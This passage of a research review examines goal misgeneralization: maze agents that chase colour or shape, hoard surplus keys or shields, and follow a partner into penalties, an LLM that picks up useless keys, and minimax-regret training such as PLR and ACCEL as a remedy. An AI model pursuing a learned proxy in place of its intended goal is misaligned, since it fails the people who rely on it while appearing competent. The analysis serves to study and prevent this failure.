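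Distractors could test the narrower claim. In the simulated training, a distractor's features lose value as long as they draw the agent away from a goal it has not fully learned. A second stage with blue diamonds as distractors among the red crosses should therefore weaken the old goal. This is plausible because the method predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors fairly well, but the published averages don't report this case separately.

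Agents trained on red diamonds and then red crosses end up with different preferences from agents trained in the reverse order, even when the two groups see exactly the same levels. Any test of constancy that ignores order gives the same result for both groups. Constancy over the whole of training therefore can't fully determine what an agent keeps, even when everyone agrees on which features were constant.

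### Shape in 2026, colour in 2022

Shape usually influenced the one-stage agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' 2022 agents favoured colour. Brown and Young attribute their result to the biases of convolutional networks and cite two earlier studies of shape bias in such networks.

Those studies give the explanation little support. The networks in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They matched a new object by shape in 68% of trials on one set of pictures and 97% on another. A network may learn from photographs of everyday objects that shape is the better guide to a label. Brown and Young's agents started from random weights, so they had no earlier training from which to learn this.

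The other study, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), trained small networks to name objects by shape and, for comparison, by colour. It notes that a network can recognize a colour from a single pixel, which is much simpler than representing a shape. If anything, this suggests that agents in the mazes would prefer colour.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) is a closer parallel to the mazes, because its networks trained on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, the researchers could recover colour almost perfectly from a network's internal activity, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than it had been before training. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers also favoured colour.

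*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures differed greatly in accuracy when the colours were reversed, and concludes that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) adds that early studies may have found a shape bias because they offered colour as the only alternative, since later work points to a reliance on local texture.

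The maze experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object in the agent's picture | 1 to 4 pixels, when visible | within a square about 13 pixels wide | within a square 16 pixels wide |
| Network | deep residual network | same design | three convolutional layers |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million in the first batch | 3 million per stage |
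| Preference | colour | varied with the test colours and the seed | usually shape |

The choice of objects affects which feature an agent prefers, even when the network and the picture format stay the same. Brown and Young's agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Their fitted strengths for colours and shapes also overlap: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

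Black is weak because the walls are black too, so colour does not help an agent tell a black object from a wall. Including black lowers the average for the colours used in training from 4.7 to 3.6, compared with 6.2 for the shapes. Leaving out the cross as well lowers the average for the shapes to 5.3. Shape's lead over colour is therefore partly a result of which objects Brown and Young chose.

How the objects are drawn also affects which feature agents follow. A diagonal line two pixels long hardly has a shape, so in 2022 colour was often the only usable cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same network design with clearly drawn objects, and their agents no longer consistently chose colour over shape. In further batches, they put the objects on a plain grey background, and the difference between the results for red and green lines disappeared.

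*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw images, often colour or background, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variance in the paper's set of coloured digits. An object in Brown and Young's mazes fills at most one square in 64, so its colour should have less of an advantage than in the digits. But the objects in the 2022 experiment took up an even smaller part of the picture, and those agents still chose by colour.

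The colour channels may have made agents more likely to follow shape in the 2026 experiment, though nobody has tested this. The floor must be lighter than black for black objects to be visible. If it is white, a red object stands out because it is dark in the green and blue channels, but a black object is dark in those channels too. An agent that had learned to find red crosses through either channel could not tell red from black, so it could only choose between a black cross and a red diamond by shape.

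The network's effect is the hardest to judge because no study has trained both designs on the same mazes. Brown and Young's network seems well suited to recognizing shapes of this size. Its first filters cover 8 by 8 pixels, and each unit in the second layer responds to an area of 20 by 20 pixels, large enough to contain a whole object. Training length is another possible cause, and Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make a feature's salience matter less.

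Changing either the objects or the pictures can shift the preference without changing the network, so the reversal between 2022 and 2026 could have happened without a difference in network bias. Training Brown and Young's network on the yellow-line mazes, and the residual network on Brown and Young's mazes, would show whether the networks' biases differ.

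## Keys and chests, and other means that agents kept as goals

In the experiments with coins, cheese and coloured shapes, the agent earned its reward as soon as it reached the right object. Many tasks also include steps that earn no reward themselves, such as fetching the key that opens a chest. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested an agent on a game with keys and chests. The agent kept fetching keys it had no use for, although training had never rewarded it for picking up a key.

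### A game with too few keys

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, a few days after Hubinger had asked for experiments like this. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up keys by stepping onto them and can carry any number. If it steps onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. If it has no key, it passes over the chest and nothing happens.

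Barnett planned to train the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. The agent would run into chests on its way to the next key, so it could do well by pursuing only keys. In the test, keys would be plentiful and chests rare, and an agent with that goal would waste time collecting keys. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which evolved when calories were scarce, though they no longer are.

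He also suggested that researchers measure the result by programming one agent to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open as many chests as possible, and then checking which of them the trained agent resembled more.

A reader of the proposal expected the outcome to depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. If it saw the whole maze, it could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which works just as well when keys are plentiful. If it saw only a few squares around itself, taking every key in sight would be sensible in training but would fail in the test. The 2022 agent saw the whole maze and still collected surplus keys.

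### All the keys before the last chest

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Procgen's Heist. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

In the test levels, the agent made detours to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The top right corner of the picture shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys while chests remained unopened.

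Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of the 2021 version of the experiment suggested that the agent instead collects all the keys and then opens all the chests, which fits most of this behaviour. Such an agent would open every chest, but later than necessary.

There is less evidence here than for the coin or the cheese. Langosco and colleagues don't say how often the agent gathered every key or how often it chased the keys in its inventory. They did not vary the ratio of keys to chests or compare the agent with Barnett's two programmed agents. They do plot the average reward, which was much lower in the test levels than in training. Whether a delay could explain such a gap depends on how much reward the agent loses by collecting the extra keys.

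### What the extra keys cost

Suppose a test level has 3 chests and 6 keys. Each opened chest pays 1, and every walk from one object to the next takes 10 steps. With the same discount of 0.999 per step as in CoinRun, a chest opened at step t is worth 0.999^t. An agent that takes each key straight to a chest opens the chests at steps 20, 40 and 60 and earns

0.999^20 + 0.999^40 + 0.999^60 ≈ 2.883.

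The table compares this with three ways of overvaluing keys.

| What the agent does | Steps at which chests open | Discounted reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each key straight to a chest | 20, 40, 60 | 2.883 | none |
| Opens two chests, gathers the other four keys, opens the last chest | 20, 40, 90 | 2.855 | 1.0% |
| Gathers all six keys, then opens the chests | 70, 80, 90 | 2.769 | 3.9% |
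| Opens two chests, then chases the keys in its inventory | 20, 40 | 1.941 | 33% |

The three surplus keys in the second row delay the last chest by 30 steps and reduce the reward by about 1%. Even an agent that gathers every key first loses less than 4%. With a steeper discount of 0.99 per step, the two agents would lose 7% and 34%, so how bad the behaviour looks depends heavily on how much the designers care about speed.

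Delays of this size can't explain why the test reward was "much lower" than the training reward. If the plot shows undiscounted reward, as such plots usually do, a delay wouldn't appear in it. The agent must have left some chests unopened, either because it was trying to collect the keys in its inventory or because time ran out. This is evidence against the description of the agent as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests in every episode.

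That inference assumes that agents could open about the same number of chests in training and test levels. They could if the researchers swapped the numbers of keys and chests, since 3 keys with 6 chests and 6 keys with 3 chests both allow three openings. But Langosco and colleagues give only the ratios of keys to chests, not the actual numbers.

### Why keys predicted reward so well

Unlike in CoinRun, the agent in the key game could learn from its training levels which event earned the reward. In every training level, it picked up keys and opened chests at different moments, and it earned a reward each time it opened a chest but never for picking up a key.

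An agent that valued only the events that give reward would never fetch a key, and so would never open a chest. To learn the game at all, it has to value situations according to the reward still to come, which is what the critic estimates. So although the result with keys seems worse for the invariance claim than the coin result was, it is more relevant to ask which features had a constant relation to future reward.

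The next table follows a level of each kind as the agent opens chests. "Keys left" includes the keys the agent is carrying.

| Chests opened so far | Training: keys left | Training: chests left | Test: keys left | Test: chests left | Openings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In training, the number of openings still possible always equals the number of keys left. In the test it always equals the number of chests left. The same holds for any level with K keys and 2K chests. After n openings, K − n keys and 2K − n chests remain, and the agent can open

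min(K − n, 2K − n) = K − n

more chests, which is the number of keys.

A critic that counted keys and ignored chests would therefore have been right in every training level, apart from the small effect of discounting. Counting chests would have worked less well, because half the chests in every training level stayed closed when the keys ran out. The critic would have had to subtract the number left closed, K, from the number of chests, and K may have differed from level to level.

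The invariance claim, applied to future reward, correctly implies that the agent should value keys. The spurious constant was the shortage of keys, which came from the level generator, not the rules of the game. During the shortage, each key was worth exactly one chest. This explains why valuing keys was a good solution in training, but nobody has examined this agent's critic, so we don't know whether the network found that solution for this reason. The policy may also have relied on different features from the critic, as in CoinRun.

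In training, gathering every key never made the agent miss a chest, whereas going to the corner sometimes made the maze agent miss the cheese when location was an imperfect cue.

### Frequent feedback, a good habit or poor planning

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they are "less sparse" than opened chests. This can't be true in the simplest sense. Every opening uses up a key, so a competent agent in training collects about as many keys as it opens chests. The gap between the two counts would be larger early in training, when an unskilled agent might pick up a key and then fail to reach a chest, although chests were so common that it would often run into one by accident.

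A better version of the argument relies on the key coming before the chest. In PPO as Langosco and colleagues configured it, the credit an action receives for a later unexpected reward shrinks by a factor of about 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949 with each step of delay. If the agent opens a chest 20 steps after picking up the key, the pickup receives only about 35% of the credit (0.949^20 ≈ 0.35). But once the critic has learned that keys lead to reward, its estimate can rise when the agent picks one up, which gives the policy credit immediately. Keys can then act as a reward that the designers never specified. However, the same process teaches an agent any useful intermediate step, so it explains why the agent values keys but not why it fails to stop collecting them.

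The failure to stop has a simpler explanation. In training, the agent opened one fewer chest for every key it left behind, so taking every key was correct whenever it had time. Taking the keys too early made little difference. In a training level with 3 keys and 6 chests, an agent that gathers all the keys first opens its chests at steps 40, 50 and 60 and earns about 1% less than one that alternates between keys and chests. The training signal against hoarding was therefore weak, and there was none against taking surplus keys, because no training level had surplus keys.

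If this is the main cause, adding levels with surplus keys should correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a gridworld version of the game. Agents trained in the ordinary way stopped overvaluing keys once about 10% of training levels had 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests.

That result also bears on whether the 2022 agent failed because it couldn't plan well enough. To stop at the right moment, an agent has to compare the keys it is carrying with the chests that are left. The 2022 network had no memory, but it didn't need any for this because both numbers were visible on the screen. The 2025 agents had a similar network, also without memory, and managed the levels with many keys after enough practice. Their input was easier to interpret, since it was a grid of yes-or-no values instead of coloured pixels. Still, the network design evidently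 allows the right policy, and the 2022 agent lacked a reason to learn it.

Poor understanding better explains why the agent chased the keys in its inventory. An agent that recognized those keys as its own would have no reason to walk towards them, whatever it valued. The policy may have learned to approach anything that looks like a key. This would rarely have caused problems in training, because a chest was usually close by and the agent had little chance to accumulate keys. A full inventory was probably as unfamiliar to the agent as the surplus of keys that filled it. This part of the behaviour is closer to a capability failure, even though it looks like an extreme desire for keys.

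Limited planning can also make a proxy useful. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, in which agents with little experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained to optimize a proxy for it. An agent that can't work out a route through several keys and chests may do better by treating each key as valuable in itself. The explanations are partly compatible, but the lack of surplus keys in training accounts for more of the behaviour than either of the others.

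### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in 2022 in a game where nobody changed the levels between training and test. The game starts with the agent, five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. An apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision reduces its reward by 1 unless it is carrying a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. Each turn, every monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun them for long. The best policy is to focus on collecting shields while there are monsters, and apples afterwards.

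Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. They used ten random seeds for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight agents in 100 test episodes. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, and did not switch fully to apples even when all the monsters were gone. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

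The presence of monsters had been constant or nearly constant in training. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this usually took longer than 25 steps, so in short episodes a shield was almost always worth having. The longer test gave agents that used their shields well time to destroy all the monsters, after which they no longer needed shields. A less competent agent would have stayed among monsters, where its preference for shields was appropriate.

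As with the keys, the training rewards distinguished the means from the goal. The agents ate some apples and earned a reward for each, but they never earned one for picking up a shield. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit this training, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agents trained on 25 steps fell between these two extremes. They went for apples more than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so they had learned part of the condition under which shields are useful.

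The agents probably had enough data to learn the rest. Each trained for at least 3 billion steps, or about 120 million episodes of 25 steps. If only one step in a thousand had been free of monsters, the agent would still have experienced 3 million such steps. But a wrong choice in one step out of a thousand hardly affects the average reward, and in an episode that ends at step 25, the mistake has little time to reduce the reward much. The agents trained on longer episodes didn't need more steps in total, because far more of their steps were free of monsters.

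The extra shields are also hard to justify as caution. An agent can carry up to ten, but five monsters can use up at most five. After the last monster is gone, another shield is useless, and collecting it takes time the agent could spend on apples.

### Following a partner into penalties

In the second case from Shah and colleagues, the means that the agent kept as a goal was a source of information. They found this example in an existing agent, MEDAL-ADR, rather than designing it to produce a failure. The agent's developers had trained it to learn from others in its environment.

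The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres on each side in the tests, with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order chosen at random for each episode, and it earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. There are 120 possible orders, so finding the right one by trial and error is inefficient. In training, the agent often had a partner, a bot programmed with the correct order. The bot could disappear partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order afterwards.

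For the test, the researchers kept the partner in place for the whole episode and changed how it behaved. With an expert partner, the agent did about as well as the expert. With an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent still followed its partner and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The agent's scores are averages over 100 runs with each kind of partner, and Shah and colleagues show randomly chosen recordings of the agent following both kinds on their website.

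The constant feature of training was that the partner, whenever there was one, went to the right sphere. Following the partner therefore coincided with visiting the spheres in the right order, just as the end of the level coincided with the coin in CoinRun. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent observed its past rewards, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties, stopped following and looked for the right order alone. But in training, following a partner competently did not lead to penalties, so the agent had no occasion to learn that penalties are a reason to stop trusting a partner.

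This case is harder to compare with the others because the developers also trained the agent to predict where its partner was relative to itself. This extra task did not reward following, but it ensured that the network kept track of the partner's position, which probably made following easier to learn. The reward and the network's own tendencies were therefore not the only influences on which of the two constant features the agent kept as a goal.

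It is also unclear whether the agent was able to do what the designers wanted. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the test, or could quickly acquire them with a little more training. The capabilities they list for this agent are moving through the world and imitating another agent. With an anti-expert as its partner, the agent would also have to work out the order by exploring, and they give no separate test of that skill. If the agent had never learned to explore, following the partner might have been its only strategy. One could check this by testing the agent with no partner and measuring how quickly it finds the order.

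Shah and colleagues report that the agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn to be selective about whom it copied. Like adding surplus keys or longer episodes, this changes the condition that made the means reliable without changing the reward.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model was mildly attracted to useless keys, although it had not been trained on the game. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a small grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant.

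When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest were toward the key. This tendency was much weaker than in the Heist agent, which routinely collected every key.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected if it took each path equally often. But something else may have led it to favour that path, and picking up the key did not make the route longer. The success rate was 71.4% with the key present and 75.5% in the same grid without it, a difference too small to be strong evidence of an effect with 100 pairs of runs.

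Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, the result resembles that of the 2022 key game, since keys are worth fetching in most games. But nobody controlled how often keys were useful in the model's training data, so the experiment can't show whether the model was drawn to keys because they were consistently useful there. The model might also be drawn to any unusual symbol on the map. Replacing the key with an object that has no use in games, such as a stone, would help separate these possibilities.

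## How many exceptional levels it takes to separate two features

In the gridworld version of the key game, agents stopped overvaluing keys once about a tenth of the training levels had more keys than chests. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues reported this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where they studied how common such exceptional levels have to be. They proved that ordinary training can overlook exceptions that are too rare, and that a different training objective would in principle work however rare they were. They tested both kinds of training in three mazes.

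### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, and let V*(θ) be the most that any policy could earn there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how well an agent can do in them while pursuing the proxy goal perfectly:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
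- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less than V*(θ) − C.

Suppose the cheese in a maze is 20 steps from the mouse and far from the corner. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the best policy earns 0.999^19 ≈ 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so the maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.98. Another mouse could visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese, which would satisfy the proxy goal perfectly and lose only a few hundredths of the reward. The definition therefore requires only that at least one policy that perfectly satisfies the proxy goal does badly. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, the maze is non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn anything.

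Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. After training, the agent faces new levels, and a larger share of them, β, are C-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, at least one of the policies where training may stop pursues the proxy goal optimally in the new levels and falls more than βC short of the best average reward there.

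The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most the whole reward, 1, in the others, so its average loss in training is at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε.

Suppose 3% of the training levels are distinguishing and training can stop with a shortfall of up to 0.05. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.03 on average, so training may stop at this policy. If 90% of the new levels are distinguishing with C = 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average across the new levels. The corner-seeker that averaged 0.98 in the earlier example is a special case.

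The theorem shows that ordinary training could produce such a policy, but it doesn't show that this is likely. The cheese-seeker is within the same tolerance and earns more reward. Which of the two a training run finds depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model.

A policy that pursues the proxy can stay within the tolerance even when α exceeds ε. If it loses only C in each distinguishing level, its average loss is αC, which is within the tolerance until α passes ε/C. The CoinRun agent missed about 41% of misplaced coins, so with a tolerance of 0.01 it could keep running right until about 2.4% of levels had a misplaced coin (0.01/0.41). A policy that pursues the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels, like the mouse that ignored only distant cheese, could stay within the tolerance with an even larger share of such levels.

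### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ).

The minimax expected regret rule picks the policy with the lowest expected regret on the mix of levels that is worst for that policy. In training, an adversary program keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret.

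An agent that always goes to the corner does badly in this contest. When 3% of levels are exceptions, its average loss is at most 0.03, but the adversary can restrict its choice to mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, which raises the loss to nearly 1. To do this, the adversary only has to find levels where the agent gets much less reward than it could. It needs no information about the proxy. As long as the agent keeps going to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where doing so earns no reward.

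By Theorem 2, if a policy is within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average reward is within ε of the best possible in any new mix of levels. The agent sees the whole level, so one policy could in principle play every level optimally, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that has an expected regret of at most ε in every mix, including the one it meets after training. The proof uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so the guarantee holds for every proxy. If the adversary's levels fall short of the worst case by η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret stay within ε of the best possible average reward in every mix.

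An adversary that selects levels for low reward instead of high regret would not work, because the lowest rewards come from levels that are impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner levels. The agents learned little and did poorly even in ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in impossible levels. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it is also low in levels that are easy for the agent, and highest in levels that are hard but solvable.

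The guarantee assumes that the designers can generate distinguishing levels and train in them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption is harder to satisfy outside games. In a maze, a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese is correct wherever the cheese is. In a more complicated task, the reward may be wrong in unusual situations the designers never thought of, and an adversary that selects high-regret levels would then train the agent thoroughly on the mistake.

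Theorem 2 also becomes weaker when the agent can see only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other. No policy can take the shortest route in both, so some regret is unavoidable, and an adversary may keep choosing these mazes even after the agent has learned all it can from them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning then stops too early, and proposed an objective that lets the agent keep improving in other levels.

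Even a correct guarantee of this kind may not rule out harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that how far a policy falls short of the best one doesn't tell us whether the outcome is mediocre or catastrophic. They suggest comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best policy scores 1 and having no agent scores 0.99. A policy within 0.02 of the best could score 0.98, which is worse than having no agent. In the maze, by contrast, a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of nearly 1 but does no damage, because nobody would collect any cheese without a mouse.

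### Three mazes with a controlled share of exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, about a quarter of which are walls, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent's input consists of separate binary grids for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object.

In the dish maze, which corresponds to the yellow lines and gems, the researchers deliberately made the accidental feature easier to detect. The cheese appears in one grid and the dish appears in six identical grids. Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward.

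The share of exceptional levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and all agents were tested on exceptional levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents trained with the standard method stopped pursuing the proxy.

| Maze | Ordinary levels | Exceptional levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | reach the corner | 10% |
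| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish on the same square | cheese and dish placed separately | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in exceptional ones they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. So they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

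The training settings suggest that agents met roughly 16,000 exceptions in a run of 200 million steps. This assumes that each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received one new level per training cycle, which gives about 1.6 million levels, one percent of them exceptions. In the corner maze, these exceptions were evidently too few to stop agents from going to the corner. This is strong evidence against the strict form of the invariance claim, since the corner, unlike the cheese, did not have a constant relation to reward across levels.

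When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish maze to 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with 0.1% exceptional levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish. By the same estimate, such a run contains about 12,000 exceptional levels, not far from the 16,000 in a standard run with 1%, so the number of exceptions may matter as well as their share. When exceptions were even rarer, the extra training brought diminishing returns.

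Agents were also much more likely to pursue the dish when more grids showed it. When only one grid showed the dish, just as only one showed the cheese, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few exceptions. The reward and the mix of levels were the same in these comparisons, so the number of exceptions needed depends on how easily the network can pick up the accidental feature, and no single percentage can hold for every task.

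In another test, the exceptional levels had the cheese only within a square region around the corner, and the researchers varied the region's size. They kept the share of exceptional levels too small for ordinary training to work, and agents trained that way did badly at every region size. The regret-based methods could still find and repeat these milder exceptions, and in some cases the agents then went for cheese anywhere in the maze.

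### How PLR and ACCEL find the exceptions

No program can search every possible level for the one with the highest regret, so practical methods approximate the adversary. The earliest regret-based method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first. As *PACE* (2026) describes it, a level generator searches for levels where the second agent succeeds and the first fails, and the difference between their scores serves as the regret.

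Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods that need no second agent. The version of prioritized level replay (PLR) they used keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some cycles, the program generates new levels from the ordinary mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. In the other cycles, the agent trains on stored levels, and the program updates their regret estimates. Levels with high regret stay in the store and the rest drop out. If one new level in a hundred is exceptional and the agent fails in it, that level is likely to stay while most of the other 99 drop out, so exceptional levels become far more common in the store than among newly generated levels.

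PLR can only repeat exceptional levels that the generator produces. ACCEL adds a step that makes 12 small random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so an edited copy of an exceptional level was usually exceptional too, and one exceptional level could lead to many similar mazes.

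This worked very well when the estimates of regret were accurate. For comparison with the practical estimates, the researchers wrote programs that calculate the best possible reward exactly, by finding the shortest path to the cheese or checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. With these exact figures, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three mazes at every positive share of exceptional levels tested, down to one in 100,000. By the estimate above, a run at that share would generate only about 16 exceptional levels in the cheese mazes.

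Calculating regret exactly requires the optimal policy, which designers would not have outside a toy maze. Some methods in these experiments instead estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average reward there. In the corner maze, every regret-based method, including those that used this estimate, succeeded when 1% of training levels were exceptions, while ordinary training needed 10%.

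The substitute failed on keys and chests. To see why, consider an agent that hoards keys, with invented numbers for one level of each kind:

| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Agent's current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The agent loses far more in the exceptional level, but it has never done well there, so the estimate treats 1.2 as nearly the best possible. In the corner maze, the mouse can correct the estimate by reaching the cheese once by chance. Opening all three chests takes several successes in a row, and chests are scarce in the exceptional levels. The program therefore selects ordinary levels more often. ACCEL then fills its store with edited copies of them, so the agent sees fewer exceptional levels than it would in the ordinary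 mix. ACCEL did worse with the substitute estimate than ordinary training did on this game, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think its greater flexibility made the bias more damaging than in PLR.

PAIRED might have this problem too. If the second agent also learned to hoard keys, both agents would score badly in the exceptional levels, and the difference between their scores would be small.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also found that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new approximation, which outperformed the existing ones in their tests. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so it is an open question whether the new approximation would fix the problem in the key game.

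*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves some of the time. Learnability could work poorly when the agent has firmly learned a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze would have low learnability despite its high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied how learnability relates to goal misgeneralization.

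When the generator produces no exceptional levels (α = 0), PLR has none to select, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL can't create any. Agents trained with either method pursued the proxy. When edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL created exceptional levels itself and prevented this failure. These agents trained, with reward, on levels where the two features didn't occur together, although those levels came from the editor instead of the generator. The result therefore doesn't show that a better objective can separate two features that always occur together.

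Michael Dennis, a co-author of the study, works at Google DeepMind and was first author of the 2020 paper that introduced PAIRED. The researchers do report the cases where regret-based training failed, including the one where it did worse than ordinary training.

### Why CoinRun needed fewer exceptions

In the 2021 CoinRun sweep, misplacing the coin in 2% of levels removed about two thirds of the goal failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat 2% as enough for CoinRun and contrast it with their own thresholds. Agents in the corner maze needed about five times that share of exceptional levels.

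The amount of reward lost doesn't explain the difference. A CoinRun agent that runs right still picks up more than half of the misplaced coins by accident, while a mouse that goes to the corner rarely finds the cheese. The mouse therefore lost more reward on each exceptional level, which should have made going to the corner easier to unlearn.

Another possible cause is the extra training data from CoinRun agents stuck at the wall. But the dish maze had the lowest threshold of the three gridworlds even though its failures are short, since reaching the dish ends the episode.

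A more promising explanation is that the number of exceptional levels needed depends on how much the agent must learn to change its goal. In the dish maze, the objects are in a different place in every level, so an agent that seeks the dish already knows how to reach any square. To seek the cheese, it only has to follow a different grid. A mouse that has always found the cheese in the same corner must learn from the exceptions both where to go and how to get there. CoinRun is closer to the dish maze, since an agent that can jump, land and avoid monsters needs few new skills to touch a coin along its route. The key game also fits this explanation, because an agent must plan a different order of visits to use surplus keys well. Nobody has tested the explanation, but one could first train agents to reach arbitrary marked squares, then see whether they need fewer exceptions in the corner maze.

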